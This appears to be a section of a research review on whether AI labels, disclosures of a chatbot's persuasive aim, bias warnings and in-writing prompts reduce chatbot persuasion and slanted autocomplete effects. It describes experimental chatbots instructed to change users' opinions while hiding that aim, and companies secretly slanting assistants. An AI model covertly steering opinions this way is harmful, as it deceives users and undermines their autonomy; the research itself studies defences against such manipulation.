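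Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label on a chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies, using the information prompt from the *Science* study. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner with the same message during it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

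A small study could easily miss a label's effect, so a difference near zero doesn't prove that the label has none. The researchers therefore decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and checked whether the whole 90% interval fell within that range. After adjustment for baseline opinions, the difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label's effect was negligible by this standard.

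The label gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But this can't fully explain why the label made no difference, because a label also made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of people without a label thought that AI had written the text.

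Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. People may have a right to know this regardless, but these results suggest that knowing it does little on its own to protect them from persuasion.

### Disclosing the aim

The third group in the chatbot experiment saw the same card with more text. The added text read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the warning throughout the chat.

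Support rose by 6.3 points among people who saw the fuller disclosure. Compared with the plain label, the fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), or about half. All three groups knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the disclosure worked even on people who already had some reason to expect persuasion.

People who saw the disclosure reported arguing back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They still wrote slightly more messages than the group without the disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), but the experiment required at least two rounds of chat. In a real campaign, some people would close the window after reading the disclosure, so it might reduce a chatbot's reach as well as its effect on those who stay.

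The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered. Learning that the chatbot would hide its aim may have made the chatbot seem dishonest. If so, a chatbot that announced its own aim might lose less influence. After reading that the chatbot would try to change their minds, participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. A disguised survey some weeks later would help distinguish real resistance from a wish to seem hard to persuade.

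Disclosing a chatbot's aim may work less well in shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two studies with 2,012 participants in total. Some participants read that a chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The researchers concluded that such disclosures appear insufficient for people to recognise AI persuasion. Online shoppers often see the word "Sponsored" and may pay less attention to it than to a card that quotes a chatbot's secret instructions.

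### Warnings about bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) compared an even-handed warning with a partisan one. The 2,144 US participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They then had a three-round conversation in which GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, argued for the view held by most academic economists.

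Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed (liberal for Republicans, conservative for Democrats). A stronger version added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The control group read nothing.

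The even-handed warning had no detectable effect. In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points after the stronger partisan warning. The reduction in persuasion is

*(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%*

with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%.

The stronger warning itself used emphasis framing. Altman had donated to both Joe Biden's re-election effort and Trump's inaugural fund, so the researchers could link him to either party by choosing which true facts to mention. A politician could use the same method to make supporters distrust a chatbot that corrects him.

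Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning can reduce how much language models change people's opinions, even without naming a side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced opinion change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

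The average reduction was 2.06 points, and unwarned participants moved 8.42 points on average. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so their ratio, about a quarter, is a misleading estimate of the proportional reduction.

In the second experiment, some people read a general warning, and others read one that also named the answer the chatbot would promote. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points and the fuller one by 3.50. The interval around each estimate was nearly seven points wide, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from naming the answer.

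The table shows these results on a common scale. For the first three messages and the last one, each percentage is the estimate in points divided by the change in the comparison group, so its interval is approximate.

| What participants read | Reduction in opinion change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model generated this text | −1% | −20% to 18% |
| You are chatting with an AI system | 0% | −20% to 19% |
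| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other side | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| The same, with details of Altman's politics | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion on this policy | 52% | 34% to 71% |

The messages that reduced the influence gave people a reason to think the system would push them in a particular direction, or that somebody might want it to. The even-handed warning described bias as a flaw that designers try to correct, and such a flaw might push either way. This difference is a plausible explanation for the results, but it is untested because the experiments also differed in topics, models and participants.

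The reductions may also be larger than they look, because some of the measured change may be drift towards the middle. Suppose opinions move by 10 points without a warning and 6 points with one, and 2 points are drift in both cases. The warning reduces total opinion change by 40%, but it reduces persuasion by half, from 8 points to 4.

A general warning has a practical advantage over disclosure of intent because it doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A company that secretly slants its assistant won't publish the assistant's instructions unless auditors can force it to, but a school or newspaper can warn people that a chatbot may be slanted. Either message may lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

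### Better judgement or less trust?

A warning that reduces all persuasion also reduces the effect of good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a chatbot tried to correct beliefs that most economists reject. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning.

In the transcripts, these people wrote and argued more than the control group, so they don't seem to have stopped listening. But the extra effort doesn't improve their judgement if it goes into defending a mistake. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (d = −0.10) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

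Some scepticism was reasonable, however, because the chatbot had instructions to choose its arguments strategically, and true claims from a one-sided source deserve less weight than the same claims from a balanced one. Whether participants discounted the chatbot's claims too much depends on how strong the omitted evidence was.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warnings (−0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.35 to 0.69). This is encouraging, but someone can keep her general trust in AI and still dismiss accurate claims in a particular conversation. To test for that, researchers would need both accurate and misleading chatbots, with and without a warning. They could then calculate

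*discernment = opinion change with an accurate chatbot − opinion change with a misleading one*

Invented results show why both chatbots are necessary.

| | Accurate chatbot (points) | Misleading chatbot (points) | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Warning that lowers all trust | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Warning that improves judgement | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Both warnings would have looked successful in an experiment with only the misleading chatbot. None of the political experiments compared accurate and misleading chatbots in this way, so they can't show whether warnings improve discernment.

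It is easier to test whether warnings help when a task has correct answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI system's bias when classifying images of tissue samples in a fictional medical setting. Even on such tasks, relying less on the system is an improvement only if people still accept its correct answers.

### Warnings about suggested wording

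The second autocomplete experiment of 2026, with 1,097 participants, tested a warning before the writing task and a debriefing immediately after it. Dolan reports that neither reduced the shift in attitudes. The debriefing's failure is also an ethical problem, because researchers who mislead participants usually rely on debriefing to undo the effects.

Descriptions of the message differ. Naaman said in Scientific American that the researchers told people the AI system would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares the message to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. Neither description includes the side the assistant would favour.

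The researchers would probably have detected a warning that halved the assistant's effect on opinions, but could have missed one that reduced it by a quarter. This rough calculation assumes four equal groups, a standard deviation of 1.2 on the five-point scale, a correlation of 0.7 between opinions measured weeks apart, and an assistant that moved opinions by nearly half a point. Under these assumptions, the interval around a warning's effect would extend about 0.14 points either side of the estimate.

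One explanation is that warnings reduce the influence of explicit arguments but not of suggested wording. Effective warnings seem to make people argue back, and a writing assistant gives them no one to argue with. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control, so a warned writer may think the danger doesn't apply to sentences she has checked. By the debriefing, she has also developed the assistant's points in her own words, and learning that it was biased gives her no new reason to reject them.

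The wording of the warning could explain the result equally well. A notice about mistakes encourages people to look for false statements, but one-sided suggestions may not contain any. DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice also failed, even though their chatbot used explicit argument.

Testing the same warnings against both forms of influence could separate these explanations, but no study has yet made this direct comparison. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss standardised testing with a chatbot or write about it with autocomplete, with both systems using the same arguments. Within each group, some people would see no warning, some a general disclaimer, and some a specific warning such as "this system will present only the case for testing". If the specific warning halved the chatbot's effect but not autocomplete's, the form of influence would matter. If it halved both,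 the earlier warnings probably failed because they were too vague.

### Prompts during writing

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Researchers have begun to test interventions that take place while people are using AI, but mostly to reduce careless use rather than to prevent changes in opinion.

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal and then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the rest had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

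| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Writing down their reasons improved students' discernment, because they rejected more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but without the extra task they still accepted nearly two thirds of the flawed suggestions. The written reasons were often superficial, such as "extra evidence always nice" in support of a suggestion with invented references. The task also took time, so it would be irritating in an email program that offers a suggestion every few seconds.

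*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a design that is less demanding for writers, a tool that shows them how closely their text resembles an AI suggestion as they write. People who tried it used the display to decide how much to reuse and when to paraphrase. But paraphrasing can lower the similarity score while keeping the assistant's idea.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao (2026) studied 149 people from India and the US and found that writers relied on an AI assistant less when they were told which values it held. Writers can learn from this message which way the suggestions may lean, which they can't from a general disclaimer, so it would be natural to test it against slanted autocomplete.

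However, people who rely less on the suggestions may still change their opinions. The 2026 autocomplete study reported a shift even among people who had accepted none of the suggested words. Researchers who test these tools against slanted suggestions will therefore need to measure people's opinions afterwards, as well as how much of the suggested text they use. They may also need a different prompt from the one the students received. Writers who justify each suggestion separately can still miss a one-sided selection, so asking them what the suggestions leave out might help more.
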